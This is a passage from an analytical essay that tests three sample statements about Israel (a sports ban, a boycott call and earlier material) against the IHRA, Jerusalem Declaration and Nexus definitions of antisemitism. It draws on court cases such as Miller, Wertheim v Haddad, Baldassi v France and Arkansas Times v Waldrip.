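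Bristol argued on appeal that the tribunal had left out the inconvenient parts of Miller's real beliefs and protected a tidier version. The judges rejected this because the university's lawyer had accepted Miller's account of his belief on the first day of the hearing. But the complaint relates to a general feature of the law, which lets claimants state the belief that the court will examine. In *Anti-Zionism as 'Protected Belief'*, an academic article published before the appeal ruling, Bolton (2025) finds something peculiar in how Miller had to present his political views as a "belief" to qualify for protection.

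Jewish reactions to the ruling differed. The Community Security Trust, a charity that protects British Jews and records antisemitic incidents, called it "utterly surreal" (Prinsley, 2026, *Ruling that David Miller was wrongfully dismissed by University of Bristol*). Levy (2026), in *David Miller’s win is not our loss*, argued that the law was right to protect even repugnant beliefs. In Levy's view, people may lawfully say that Israel should not exist, but may not advocate or use force to bring that about.

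The University of Bristol said it was disappointed. Employment tribunals across Great Britain now have to follow the appeal ruling, though Dickinson sees hints that the university may take the case to the Court of Appeal.

### Wertheim v Haddad

In the Australian case, by contrast, Jewish applicants sued over speeches about Jews. Peter Wertheim and Robert Goot, officers of the Executive Council of Australian Jewry, sued William Haddad, an Islamic preacher in Sydney. *Wertheim v Haddad* (2025), decided by the Federal Court of Australia, concerned three lectures, a sermon and an interview that his religious center had put online. Section 18C of the Racial Discrimination Act makes a public act unlawful if it is done because of people's race or ethnic origin and is reasonably likely to offend, insult, humiliate or intimidate them. The applicants won, and Justice Angus Stewart ordered Haddad to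 remove the offending material, refrain from similar conduct and pay their costs.

He did not treat everything in the recordings as an attack on Jews. According to the Australian public broadcaster SBS, he found that one of the speeches was specifically about Israel, its army and "Zionist entities". He said that disparaging Zionism is disparaging "a philosophy or ideology and not a race or ethnic group". He based his reasoning on how the words would be understood by an ordinary listener, who knows that not all Jews are Zionists or support Israel's actions in Gaza. Pearls and Irritations' *Kostakidis to go before court, after judiciary recognises anti-Zionism is not antisemitism* (2025) quotes this part of his reasoning at greater length.

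Stewart also argued that blaming Jews for what Israel does is antisemitic because Jews and Israel are not the same thing, and that criticizing Israel is therefore not criticizing Jews. He called the second conclusion the "corollary" of the first, so anyone who relies on the first has to accept the second. The argument works well for criticism of Israel's conduct. It is less decisive for statement 1, because a supporter of the IHRA example can agree that Jews are not responsible for Israel's actions and still maintain that denying them a state wrongs them as a people.

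The court also heard little opposition on this point. The applicants' lawyers accepted that political criticism of Israel, however inflammatory, is not by its nature criticism of Jews in general, according to Pearls and Irritations' *It is not antisemitic to criticise Israel says federal court judge*. Bristol had made a similar concession by declining to call Miller antisemitic. Neither case required a judge to choose between fully argued positions on whether calling Israel's existence racist is antisemitic.

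## The demand that Israel meet a standard not applied to other countries

Statement 2, "Suspend Israel from international sport for its conduct in Gaza", criticizes what a government has done. It does not mention Jews, Zionism or Israel's right to exist. The only reason to suspect antisemitism is that the speaker does not mention other states, which may mean that he holds Israel to a standard he applies to no other country. One of the IHRA definition's eleven examples covers this kind of double standard, which it describes as requiring of Israel "a behavior not expected or demanded of any other democratic nation". Judged by its words alone, statement 2 is not antisemitic under the Jerusalem Declaration or the Nexus Document, but the IHRA definition does not settle the question.

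### Attention, rules and remedies

People use "double standard" to describe three things. A person may pay more attention to Israel than to other countries, such as by marching about Gaza but never about Sudan. They may judge the same conduct by a stricter rule, calling civilian deaths a crime when Israel's army causes them but a tragedy of war when another army does. Or they may condemn several governments in the same terms but demand action, such as expulsion from football, only against Israel.

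Judging Israel by a stricter rule than other countries is the clearest case of unfairness, because the critic contradicts himself. Giving Israel more attention involves no contradiction, since nobody can campaign about everything. Demanding a harsher remedy against Israel may have a practical explanation. A campaigner might think that a sporting ban would put pressure on Israel, whose teams play in European competitions, but would mean little to Sudan's generals.

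IHRA's phrase about requiring "a behavior" of Israel best fits a stricter rule. Talking about Israel more than about other countries does not require anything of Israel. Statement 2 asks sports federations to penalize Israel, so it fits the example only if the reader takes the penalty to imply that Israel must change its conduct in Gaza or stay out of competitions. That is a natural reading, but it doesn't show that the speaker would excuse the same conduct in another democracy.

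Sharansky's three-part "3D" test covers more. In *3D Test of Anti-Semitism*, Sharansky (2004), then the Israeli minister in charge of monitoring antisemitism, called it antisemitic "when criticism of Israel is applied selectively". His first complaint was about attention: the United Nations, he said, singled out Israel for human rights abuses while ignoring China, Iran, Cuba and Syria. He also complained that the International Red Cross refused to admit Magen David Adom, alone among the world's ambulance services. This second complaint is closer to statement 2 because it concerns exclusion from an international body. The office of Germany's federal commissioner on antisemitism presents the test as a tool for recognizing antisemitism, along with a fourth D proposed by two scholars, "derealisation", for extremely distorted depictions of Israel.

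Some people apply the idea of a double standard even more widely. *A General Framework for Defining Antisemitism* (Dayan, 2026), a review for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), gives the example of women's organizations that condemned Hamas's sexual crimes of October 7, 2023, late or not at all. The complaint about unequal concern for Israeli victims may be serious, but IHRA's wording does not cover it, because those organizations were not requiring any behavior of Israel.

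### Applying the IHRA example

A reader applies the example by identifying the demand, choosing the states to compare Israel with, and checking whether the speaker makes the same demand of those states or would if asked.

Whether a demand counts as one also made of other countries can depend on how the reader describes it. If it is described as a call to punish a state for killing civilians, people make the same demand of many countries. There may be no comparable case if it is described as a call to ban a state from every sport over a war that began with an attack on that state. A fair description stays close to what the speaker said, which was that a country should be suspended from sport because of its conduct in a war.

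The example compares Israel with other democratic nations. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003, and football's governing bodies let both go on playing. An accuser can therefore argue that the speaker of statement 2 is asking for something that democracies do not normally face. The speaker may answer that few democracies have recently fought a war like the one in Gaza, so the comparison shows little. He may also object to the word "other", which implies that Israel is a democracy. Some critics deny that it is, because millions of Palestinians in the West Bank live under its military control and cannot vote in its elections.

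The last step is the hardest, partly because the wording doesn't specify whose expectations count. If anyone's count, a single campaigner who wanted the United States banned over Iraq would be enough to defeat the charge. If only the speaker's count, his silence about other democracies is evidence of a double standard but not proof, because the example covers behavior "expected or demanded", and he may expect of every democracy what he has so far demanded only of Israel.

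The reader can ask the speaker whether federations should have suspended the United States over Iraq. If he says yes, he has no double standard on this point, even if he usually talks about Israel. If he says no, he may have a reason that would apply to any country, such as the number of civilians killed or the blocking of food supplies, and the reader has to judge whether it is his real reason. If he says no and cannot explain the difference, his demand fits IHRA's example, though IHRA's context clause still applies. The reader cannot run this test when the speaker is an anonymous account that does not reply.

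### The suspensions of Russia and South Africa

IHRA's sentence protecting criticism of Israel compares it with criticism of "any other country", while the example compares Israel only with other democracies. The two best-known suspensions from international football show why this difference matters.

On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies, suspended all Russian national and club teams "until further notice". In their joint announcement, FIFA (2022), they expressed solidarity with the people affected in Ukraine and cited no rule that Russia's football association had broken. UEFA has kept Russian teams out for the 2026/27 season, according to Euronews' *UEFA extends ban on Russian teams in football competitions* (2026). Russia is also not among the 54 teams in the qualifying draw for the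 2028 European Championship, although its ally Belarus is, according to UA.News' *Russia was barred from qualifying for Euro 2028*. FIFA has made one exception, for an under-15 tournament in Azerbaijan, which TV-SHENJA's *Rusia rikthehet në futbollin ndërkombëtar pas katër vitesh* describes as the first easing of football's sanctions.

Football's treatment of Russia is now unusual. By November 2026, Russians could again compete under their own flag in handball, archery, judo and volleyball, according to 444.hu's *Egy krími futballcsapat sikere miatt kizárhatják az orosz szövetséget az UEFA-ból* (2026), while sports such as basketball and rugby kept a full ban. The suspension demanded in Statement 2 covers "international sport" as a whole, so the comparison with Russia was stronger in 2022 than it is today.

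FIFA first suspended South Africa over segregation within football, not the conduct of a war. In 1960 its congress prohibited racial discrimination by national associations and gave South Africa's whites-only association twelve months to comply, as Alegi and Bolsmann recount in *From Apartheid to Unity*. The association did not comply, and FIFA suspended it in September 1961. FIFA's executive committee temporarily readmitted it in 1963, after FIFA's president visited and reported no willful discrimination, but the congress restored the suspension the next year. FIFA expelled the association in July 1976, a month after police shot schoolchildren in Soweto. By then FIFA was also making readmission conditional on the end of the apartheid laws, which were the government's responsibility. South Africa did not return until 1992.

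Apartheid South Africa was not a democracy, because it denied most of its people the vote, and Russia is not one, because its elections do not offer a real choice. A speaker who criticizes Israel can point to similar criticism of either country under IHRA's protective sentence, which refers to "any other country," but not under its double-standards example, which refers to "any other democratic nation."

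| Comparison | What FIFA did | Under "any other country" | Under "any other democratic nation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia since 2022 | Suspended its teams after the invasion of Ukraine | Protects the speaker, if the reader finds the cases similar | Does not count |
| Apartheid South Africa | Suspended and later expelled its association over racial discrimination | Gives weaker protection, because the grounds differ | Does not count |
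| United States and Britain after invading Iraq | Took no action | Gives no protection | Counts against the speaker, unless he would have suspended them too |
| China | Took no action over human rights | Gives no protection | Does not count |

Suppose a speaker wants football to ban Israel as it banned Russia. The IHRA definition states that criticism of Israel "cannot be regarded as antisemitic" if it is similar to criticism of some other country. A reader who starts from this sentence will clear the speaker, because people made the same demand about Russia. But the definition also lists examples of what could be antisemitic, including requiring of Israel behavior "not expected or demanded of any other democratic nation". A reader who starts from this example will say that Russia is irrelevant because it isn't a democracy, and that football has not banned democracies at war. The definition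 doesn't state which passage takes priority. The first has the firmer wording ("cannot", against "could"), which favors the speaker, but it applies only if the two cases are "similar". Israel's defenders reply that Russia began a war of conquest, whereas Israel was responding to the Hamas attack of October 7. The speaker can answer that he objects to how Israel fought, whoever began the war.

IHRA's limit to democracies can help critics of Israel too. In *UEFA can no longer ignore anti-Israel discrimination on the football pitch*, Bernstein (2026), a former chairman of the English Football Association, accuses Ireland of singling Israel out. He objects that Irish players wore black armbands and refused to shake hands when they played Israel in autumn 2026, though Ireland had hosted Qatar for a friendly match and its cricketers had played Taliban-controlled Afghanistan. He does not think Ireland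 should have boycotted those games, only that it should have spoken out about them. His charge has some force as a complaint about selective protest. But Qatar and Afghanistan are not democracies, and neither are the four states that Sharansky named, so a person who expects more of Israel than of the Taliban may fail Sharansky's test without matching IHRA's example.

Whether a speaker seems to apply a double standard to Israel can depend on which country it is compared with, as the case of Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, shows. In September 2025 he said that "neither Russia nor Israel should participate in any international competition", according to TRT World's *Spanish PM urges Israel's ban from global sport*. He made the same demand of both countries, so he was not silent in the way statement 2 assumes. Nació Digital's *Israel respon a Pedro Sánchez i l'acusa de «difondre antisemitisme»*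 reports that, in a separate dispute over the European Union's agreement with Israel, Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, accused Sánchez of spreading antisemitism and of a double standard, citing his relations with Turkey and Venezuela. Sánchez looks consistent when Israel is compared with Russia, but less so when it is compared with Turkey. Sa'ar called Turkey and Venezuela totalitarian, so he too went beyond IHRA's wording.

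A more specific demand can have a closer parallel. Amnesty International USA's *Israel's Participation in the UEFA Nations League is a Betrayal of Palestinians* (2026) calls for the suspension of Israel's football association because it refuses to exclude clubs based in West Bank settlements. FIFA and UEFA do not allow clubs from occupied Ukrainian territory to play in Russia's leagues. When a Crimean club won promotion to Russia's professional third tier in 2026, 444.hu reported that the Russian association could lose its membership of both bodies if the club was admitted. FIFA has been more lenient with Israel. In March 2026 it fined the Israeli association 150,000 Swiss francs for breaching anti-discrimination rules but took no action on a Palestinian request to suspend it over the settlement clubs, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *FIFA fines Israel, denies key Palestinian complaint*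 (2026). Amnesty can therefore ask FIFA and UEFA to enforce a rule against Israel that they already apply to Russia. Statement 2 is about conduct in Gaza, so its speaker has to rely on the looser comparison between the wars.

### Guideline 15 of the Jerusalem Declaration

*The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* lets a reader judge a statement without comparing Israel with other countries. Guideline 15 says that criticism that some people may see as reflecting a "double standard" is not antisemitic "in and of itself", on the grounds that speech can be unreasonable without being antisemitic. A reader can therefore think statement 2 is hypocritical or unfair to Israeli athletes and still judge it not antisemitic.

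Dayan summarizes the guideline as saying that such statements are not antisemitic, which leaves out the words "in and of itself". Under the full wording, a double standard can be evidence of antisemitism, though not proof. If the speaker had, over time, defended every other army accused of killing civilians, and had also claimed that Jews control the sports federations, the general guideline on conspiracy myths would apply to that claim. His unequal treatment of Israel would then be further evidence of antisemitism.

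Guideline 13 of the JDA applies the same norms of debate to Israel and Palestine as to other states and national conflicts. This mainly protects critics, who may say about Israel what people say about other governments. It also implies that Israel is entitled to the same standards of argument as other states. But guideline 13 doesn't make a breach of those norms antisemitic, and guideline 15 rules out calling it antisemitic without further evidence.

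### "Solely because it is a Jewish state"

The Nexus Project, in item 9 of its first list, classes it as antisemitic to hold Israel to another standard than other countries "solely because it is a Jewish state". It also says, in the last item of its second list, that paying disproportionate attention to Israel, or treating it differently, is "not prima facie proof of antisemitism". Prima facie proof is evidence strong enough to establish a charge unless the accused answers it. Under Nexus, then, a speaker's silence about other states does not by itself establish antisemitism, even if the speaker does not explain it.

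Dayan groups Nexus with IHRA as a definition that treats double standards as antisemitic. Item 9 does treat them that way, but the review does not mention the clause on disproportionate attention, and that clause changes the verdict on statement 2.

Because item 9 uses the word "solely", applying it requires evidence that Israel's being a Jewish state is the whole explanation for the different standard. The item does not strictly apply to a speaker who is angry about Gaza and also dislikes the idea of a Jewish state, because he has two reasons. He could still fall under Nexus's core definition if his hostility were toward Jews.

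The most direct evidence of a speaker's motive would be his own words, such as a statement that a Jewish state had no place in the Olympics whatever it did. Without an admission, a reader can test the reasons he gives. Suppose an American says he concentrates on Israel because his government arms it. This resembles US aid, one of the innocent explanations Nexus gives. The United States also armed Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen, so a reader might ask whether sports federations should have suspended the Saudis too. If he agrees, his reason holds up. If he switches to another reason, then drops that one too once it would apply to a different country, he is more likely to be hiding his real motive.

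Even this does not meet item 9. The speaker may know little about Yemen, or may have taken his opinions from a political party that cares about Gaza. Either would explain the inconsistency without any hostility to a Jewish state. Item 9 describes a real form of prejudice, but a reader will seldom have enough evidence to apply it to someone who has said only "Suspend Israel from international sport for its conduct in Gaza".

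### Whether unequal treatment reveals prejudice

Supporters of a double-standards test argue that even accurate criticism of Israel can be discriminatory if the critic overlooks the same conduct elsewhere. In the same way, a manager who dismisses a Jewish employee for lateness but overlooks it in everyone else has discriminated, even though the employee really was late. Sharansky thought an outward test was necessary because the newer antisemitism can hide behind "the veneer of legitimate criticism", often in the language of human rights. AJC (2020) similarly says IHRA's examples about Israel are meant to show where animus toward Israel becomes antisemitism.

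The strongest evidence on this side concerns institutions. In *What Nexus Gets Wrong and IHRA Gets Right With Antisemitism*, Speyer cites UN Watch, a group that monitors the United Nations, which counted 112 UN resolutions condemning Israel since 2015, against 12 for Russia, six for North Korea and five for Iran. Speyer, who works for a group that opposes anti-Israel campaigns at universities, argues that the innocent reasons Nexus offers for focusing on Israel cannot explain this, because a UN body has no personal reasons to care more about Israel and does not answer to American taxpayers.

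This is a good objection to applying Nexus's explanations to the UN, but it is less useful against the speaker of statement 2. An international body has a duty to treat its members equally and votes on many countries over many years, so its record can reveal a bias. A private person has no such duty and usually no such record. The figures also measure attention, and do not by themselves show why governments voted as they did.

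The manager in the example is also more like FIFA than like a football fan, because he makes decisions about all his employees and an investigator can compare those decisions. Sánchez made this kind of comparison to criticize the sports bodies when he asked why they had expelled Russia and not Israel. Both sides accuse international institutions of double standards, but they disagree about whether Israel is treated more harshly or more leniently than other countries.

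In *Flaws in the Nexus Task Force Definition Of Antisemitism*, the pro-Israel education group StandWithUs objects that Nexus puts intent above impact, and shares the Antisemitism Policy Trust's worry about easy denials. It prefers IHRA, which it reads as not making a finding of antisemitism depend on intention. But under item 9 a reader can also look at how the speaker treats comparable countries. StandWithUs also accepts that readers must judge each case of disproportionate focus individually, which in practice is close to saying that such a focus is not prima facie proof of antisemitism.

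The INSS review takes a middle position on motive. Dayan recommends wider adoption of the IHRA definition but considers it reasonable to assume that a person whose motive is mainly political is not antisemitic. Dayan cautions, however, that some people conceal their motives. The review classifies protests against Israel's policies in Gaza as legitimate criticism, even when they exaggerate, unless they go further, for instance by calling for Israel's destruction. Statement 2 is a protest of that kind, so under this approach it would probably not be judged antisemitic unless other evidence appeared. Dayan recommends education for people whose conduct is a problem but whose motives are not.

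### What a single statement can show

Opponents of the test regard selective concern as a normal part of politics. People take up causes because of family, religion, a trip abroad or something they saw on the news. Campaigners against apartheid did not have to prove that they had campaigned equally hard against every other dictatorship in Africa, though South Africa's defenders often complained that they hadn't. In *What is the IHRA Working Definition of Anti-Semitism?*, IMEU, a pro-Palestinian institute, lists the double-standards example among the "highly problematic" parts of the definition and accuses the definition of conflating legitimate criticism with antisemitism.

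Supporters answer that although each person's choice may be innocent, antisemitism is likely to be part of the explanation if millions of people independently choose the same foreign cause and that cause is opposition to the world's only Jewish state. They may be right, but this does not identify which speakers are prejudiced. It is a better argument for studying trends than for judging one person who wants Israel excluded from the Olympics. Kenneth Stern says he had the study of trends in mind for the original definition.

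This criterion is also hard to apply in practice because a single statement cannot show a speaker's other views. Someone who posts about Israel may have written to his football association about Russia years earlier. A reader who sees only the post knows that it does not mention other states, but neither does most criticism of any country. This uncertainty is probably one reason why annotators, who label such posts for research, often disagree about this category.

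Defenders of the IHRA definition reply that its context clause exists so that investigators can check whether a speaker holds other countries to the same standard, either by reading the speaker's other posts or by asking. A university or sports federation can do this when it is dealing with a named person. It is much harder for anyone sorting thousands of short posts, who will be tempted to treat silence about other countries as evidence of a double standard. The same argument about singling out Israel arises over boycotts.

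Critics of the test add that it can itself become a double standard. People who condemn Russia or China rarely have to list other offenders before they are taken seriously, so requiring this of Israel's critics treats Israel more favorably than other countries. Supporters say they only want Israel's critics to explain, when asked, why they condemn Israel and not the others.

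## The call to boycott Israel

Statement 3, "Boycott Israeli goods, universities and artists until Israel complies with international law", calls for pressure on people who do not run the Israeli government. Growers, academics and musicians could lose sales or invitations because of its decisions. Supporters regard this as ordinary political protest, like the boycott of apartheid South Africa. Opponents say it punishes people for belonging to the Jewish state. As worded, the statement is not antisemitic under the Jerusalem Declaration or the Nexus Document. The IHRA definition does not mention boycotts, so it does not settle whether the statement is antisemitic.

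### The three demands of BDS

The wording of statement 3 resembles the founding call of BDS, the Palestinian-led campaign for boycott, divestment and sanctions against Israel. About 170 Palestinian parties, unions and associations issued the call on July 9, 2005, a year after the International Court of Justice advised that Israel's wall in occupied territory was contrary to international law. They asked for measures against Israel "until it complies with international law and universal principles of human rights". The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Baldassi and Others v. France* (2020) quotes the call's three demands. Israel must:

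1. end its "occupation and colonization of all Arab lands" and dismantle the wall;
2. recognize the right of its Arab-Palestinian citizens to full equality;
3. uphold and promote the right of Palestinian refugees to go back to the homes and property they left, which the call bases on UN resolution 194.

The first demand is ambiguous because it gives no date or border for "all Arab lands". Just Vision summarizes it as an end to the military occupation of the Occupied Palestinian Territories, which would leave Israel within its pre-1967 lines. A hostile reader can take "all Arab lands" to include Israel itself.

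The third demand is the most disputed. In resolution 194 of December 1948, the UN General Assembly called for refugees who wished to go home and live in peace with their neighbors to be allowed to do so, and for the others to be compensated. The UN agency for Palestinian refugees now has nearly six million people registered, most of them descendants of the original refugees. Israel has more than seven million Jewish residents and about two million Arab citizens. If most of the refugees moved to Israel, Jews could become a minority there.

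Opponents conclude that meeting the demand would end Israel as a Jewish state, and that the call does not state this openly. In JNS's *Appeals court rules Arkansas anti-BDS law does not violate First Amendment*, Marc Stern, the American Jewish Committee's chief legal officer, describes BDS as a movement "whose primary aim is to eliminate the State of Israel". Opponents add that refugees could settle in a future Palestinian state or accept compensation, and that the call does not propose this compromise.

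Supporters answer that return is a right of the people who lost their homes, and that a government's wish to preserve an ethnic majority cannot cancel it. They expect many refugees to prefer compensation. Dropping the demand would also abandon a large part of the Palestinian people. BADIL, which published the call, lists refugees first among the groups the call's signatories represent. The call also does not propose abolishing Israel. Its second demand is equality for Arab citizens of Israel, which presupposes that the state continues to exist.

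Part of this disagreement is about what it means to end a state. An Israel with a Palestinian majority could keep its name, borders and seat at the United Nations, but it would no longer be the state that Zionists set out to build. Someone who thinks a Jewish majority is essential to Israel will think full return abolishes the state, while someone who thinks of Israel as its citizens and institutions may see full return as a change in who lives there.

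### Two routes to a verdict under the IHRA definition

Supporters of the IHRA definition who consider statement 3 antisemitic usually rely on one of two examples. Both require premises that are not in the text.

Statement 3 demands compliance with international law, which people expect of every democracy, so on a literal reading it does not fit the double-standards example. An accuser has to argue either that the boycott itself is the unequal treatment or that the speaker has an unusual idea of what the law requires. The second argument is stronger if the speaker has the third BDS demand in mind. Supporters of Israel argue that no other democracy is under pressure to admit millions of descendants of people who left during a war in the 1940s. Their opponents can cite the 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia, which gave refugees the right to return to their homes even where another ethnic group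 had become dominant. That comparison only partly supports them, because the Bosnians had been away for a few years at most.

The self-determination example requires more steps. The accuser has to show that the speaker shares the aims of BDS, that those aims include the return of the refugees in large numbers, that this would end the Jewish majority, and that this loss would deny Jews self-determination. A shopper who stops buying Israeli avocados because of the war in Gaza may never have heard of resolution 194. The accuser can reply that statement 3 closely follows the title of the founding call. This is some evidence of a connection, but people also use the phrase "complies with international law" about many governments.

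A reader who can question the speaker might ask whether the boycott should stop if Israel left the West Bank and Gaza but still refused to admit refugees. If the speaker says yes, the self-determination argument fails, because Israel could meet the demand and remain a Jewish state. If the speaker says no, the reader has to take a position on the refugee dispute and on whether self-determination requires a state with a Jewish majority.

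IHRA's protection for criticism "similar to that leveled against any other country" may also help the speaker, because campaigners have boycotted South Africa, Russia and many other countries. But a boycott is an action as well as a criticism, so an accuser can argue that the protection covers the speaker's reasons for a boycott but not the boycott itself.

The IHRA definition does not settle whether calls to boycott Israel are antisemitic, so institutions that use it have decided for themselves. The German parliament and one codebook for labeling online posts, for example, both class such calls as antisemitic.

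### The exemptions in the Jerusalem Declaration and Nexus

Guideline 14 of *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* calls boycott, divestment and sanctions (BDS) "commonplace, non-violent forms of political protest against states" and says that in Israel's case they are not antisemitic "in and of themselves". The scholars who signed the declaration disagree with one another about BDS, and in their published answers to questions they deny that the guideline supports it. According to those answers, a boycott can still be antisemitic, and readers should apply general guidelines 1 to 5 to decide whether it is, which will sometimes require a judgment call.

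Whether a leaflet asking shoppers not to buy Israeli dates is antisemitic under guidelines 1 to 5 of the Jerusalem Declaration depends on the reason or image that accompanies the request. The leaflet would be antisemitic under guideline 1 if it said that Jews are greedy by nature, and under guideline 2 if it said that a Jewish conspiracy controls the supermarkets. A drawing of a merchant with a grotesque nose would fall under guideline 3. Guideline 4, on coded speech, could apply if the leaflet portrayed Israel as the ultimate evil or claimed that the Rothschilds run the date trade. Guideline 5 would apply if it claimed that the Holocaust never happened and that Israel lives off the story.

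The JDA's guidelines about Israel can also apply. In 2015 a Spanish reggae festival, under pressure from local boycott campaigners, dropped the American Jewish singer Matisyahu after he declined to state his support for a Palestinian state. It later apologized and invited him back. Guideline 8 treats it as antisemitic to require people, because they are Jewish, to condemn Israel or Zionism in public. The festival asked Matisyahu to endorse a Palestinian state, not to condemn Israel, but if it singled him out because he was Jewish, its demand was at least close to the one in the guideline. It would also have discriminated against him as a Jew, which is antisemitic under the JDA's core definition.

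The Nexus Project does not mention boycotts, but its general rule is that "nonviolent political action" against Israel or its policies is not antisemitic in itself. This rule covers a peaceful consumer boycott but not smashing the windows of a shop that sells Israeli goods, though such violence alone would not prove antisemitism. The rule also would not protect a speaker who called for a boycott only because Israel is a Jewish state, which item 9 on Nexus's first list treats as antisemitic.

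Both exemptions concern action against a state, so they help someone who boycotts a country's exports more than someone who refuses to deal with a particular person.

### Five targets

| Target | IHRA definition | Jerusalem Declaration | Nexus Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods from West Bank settlements | Leaves open, with a good argument for clearing | Clears | Clears |
| All Israeli goods | Leaves open; many supporters flag | Clears | Clears, unless the sole reason is that Israel is a Jewish state |
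| An Israeli university | Leaves open; many supporters flag | Clears | Clears, if the protest is about the state or its policies |
| An individual Israeli academic | Leaves open; flags if the reason is that the academic is Jewish | Leaves open; flags if the reason is that the academic is Jewish | Leaves open; flags if the reason is that the academic is Jewish |
| A Jewish-owned shop abroad, chosen because its owner is Jewish | Flags | Flags | Flags |

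A boycott of settlement goods is the hardest kind to describe as an attack on Israel's existence. Its supporters object to what Israel does outside its pre-1967 lines and still buy goods made inside them. The European Union took a similar step when it banned imports from Crimea after Russia annexed it in 2014. To call a settlement boycott antisemitic on the grounds that it denies Jewish self-determination, an accuser would have to add that the Jewish people's right extends to the West Bank. Some supporters of the settlements believe it does, because the area contains many of the places in the Hebrew Bible, but the IHRA text does not mention borders.

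A boycott of all Israeli goods also affects companies that have nothing to do with the occupation. The French government made this objection before the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that campaigners who target every Israeli producer impose "a form of collective responsibility" on them for the Israeli government's policy. This complaint about fairness is reasonable, but it does not match IHRA's example about collective responsibility, which concerns Jews, because many Israeli producers are not Jewish. Campaigners reply that sanctions on any country hurt people who did not choose its policies.

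Israeli universities are closer to the state than most companies, since the government funds them and some do research for the army. One, Ariel University, is in a West Bank settlement. Campaigners cite these links as their reason for a boycott. Opponents say universities also employ many of the government's sharpest critics and teach thousands of Arab students, so a boycott weakens people who might help change Israeli policy. The definitions do not address whether a boycott is wise. An Israeli state university is also not obviously one of the "Jewish community institutions" in IHRA's core definition, because it serves citizens of every religion.

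The verdict is less certain when the target is an individual. According to Just Vision, the academic boycott targets professors who speak on behalf of Israeli institutions, and the boycott of artists may extend to those whom campaigners see as helping the government whitewash the occupation. Statement 3 calls for a boycott of "artists" without that limit, so it could exclude a novelist who has spent her life criticizing the occupation.

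Suppose a conference excludes a Jewish historian from Haifa on the grounds that she works for an Israeli university, but welcomes her Arab colleague. The organizers are then probably choosing by Jewishness or by an assumption about what Jews believe. The JDA's core definition would apply, because it covers discrimination against Jews as Jews, and so would its guideline 7, on treating Jews as agents of Israel. The third item of Nexus's first list covers the same conduct, and a reader could apply the IHRA example about holding Jews collectively responsible. Excluding both historians would be discrimination by nationality or employer, which may be unfair but is weaker evidence of hostility to Jews.

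All three definitions classify the boycott of a shop in Paris or Chicago as antisemitic if campaigners chose the shop because its owner is Jewish. The relevant IHRA example is "Holding Jews collectively responsible for actions of the state of Israel". Under the JDA, the boycott fits the core definition and guideline 7. Nexus item 3 covers holding people, "because they are Jewish, a priori culpable" for wrongdoing by Israel, meaning culpable before anyone considers what they have done.

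Campaigners may picket a Jewish-owned shop because it sells wine from a settlement, rather than because "its owner is Jewish". They would then have the same complaint about a supermarket chain that sells the wine. If they picket only the Jewish-owned shop, the wine is probably a pretext.

### Supermarket protests in France

Whether a boycott is antisemitic under these definitions does not determine whether it is lawful. In most countries, a customer who avoids a shop because its owner is Jewish breaks no law, although this is antisemitic under all three definitions. A government may also restrict a boycott that is not antisemitic under either the JDA or Nexus, for example to protect trade.

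In *Baldassi*, the European Court of Human Rights considered whether France could punish people for calling for a boycott of Israeli products. Members of Collectif Palestine 68 had entered a hypermarket near Mulhouse in September 2009 and May 2010. On the first visit they put products they believed to be Israeli in trolleys where customers could see them, and handed out leaflets. On the second they also collected signatures. There was no violence or damage. A criminal court acquitted them, but in 2013 the Colmar Court of Appeal convicted them of inciting discrimination against producers because of their origin, and gave each a suspended fine of 1,000 euros for each protest they joined.

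In June 2020 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that the convictions violated the protesters' freedom of expression. The judges described a boycott as "first and foremost a means of expressing opinions by way of protest". They accepted that a boycott call also asks people to treat some producers differently, which can amount to a call for discrimination depending on the circumstances, but said it does not necessarily do so. The French appeal court had treated every call to boycott products because of their origin as a crime, without examining what these protesters said, why they said it or in what circumstances.

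The judges therefore did not protect every call for a boycott. They also distinguished the protesters from Jean-Claude Willem, a French mayor who announced in 2002 that he had asked his town's catering service to stop buying Israeli food. The court had upheld his conviction in 2009. As mayor, Willem had a duty of neutrality, controlled public money, and acted without a debate or vote in the council. The supermarket protesters were ordinary citizens trying to start a debate among shoppers. This distinction did not depend on whether Willem disliked Jews, and under the definitions his reasons would count the same whether or not he held office.

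The court addressed antisemitism only indirectly. The judges noted that France had not convicted the protesters of making antisemitic statements. They also quoted a 2019 report by the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion, who regards boycotts as legitimate political expression but would condemn those that use antisemitic tropes, reject Israel's right to exist or advocate discrimination against Jews because of their religion. He agrees with the JDA on boycotts themselves but is closer to the IHRA definition on Israel's right to exist. The award against France included 7,000 euros to each protester for non-financial harm, according to the court's summary, *Criminal conviction of activists involved in the BDS campaign boycotting products imported* (2020).

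### Boycott laws in the United States

American courts have focused on the refusal to buy. In 2017 Arkansas passed Act 710, which requires companies seeking public contracts to certify that they are not boycotting Israel and won't during the contract. The law exempts contracts worth less than $1,000 and companies that charge at least 20% less than the cheapest competitor that signs the certification. The *Arkansas Times*, a newspaper that had contracts with a public college, sued. A three-judge panel ruled in its favor in 2021. The free speech group FIRE then wrote in *Eighth Circuit* that supporters of such laws should note "their poor record in court".

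The full US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reversed that result in June 2022, in *Arkansas Times LP v. Mark Waldrip*. The majority distinguished speech about a boycott from the decision not to buy. In 1982 the Supreme Court had protected a civil rights boycott of white-owned businesses, but the majority read that ruling as covering the marches, speeches and pickets, not the purchasing decisions. It reasoned that an observer who sees a company buy from someone else cannot tell whether the company is protesting or has found a better price. It concluded that such choices are "not inherently expressive" and that a state may refuse to contract with companies that make them.

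On this reasoning, the newspaper could print statement 3 and keep its contracts, but it could not act on the statement and keep them. The dissenting judge, Jane Kelly, doubted that the law was so narrow. It covers refusals to deal and "other actions" intended to limit commercial relations with Israel. She thought those actions could include putting up anti-Israel signs, donating to a boycott campaign or urging others to join one. The majority read "other actions" as purely commercial because the items before it in the list were commercial, and because Arkansas judges prefer an interpretation that keeps a law constitutional.

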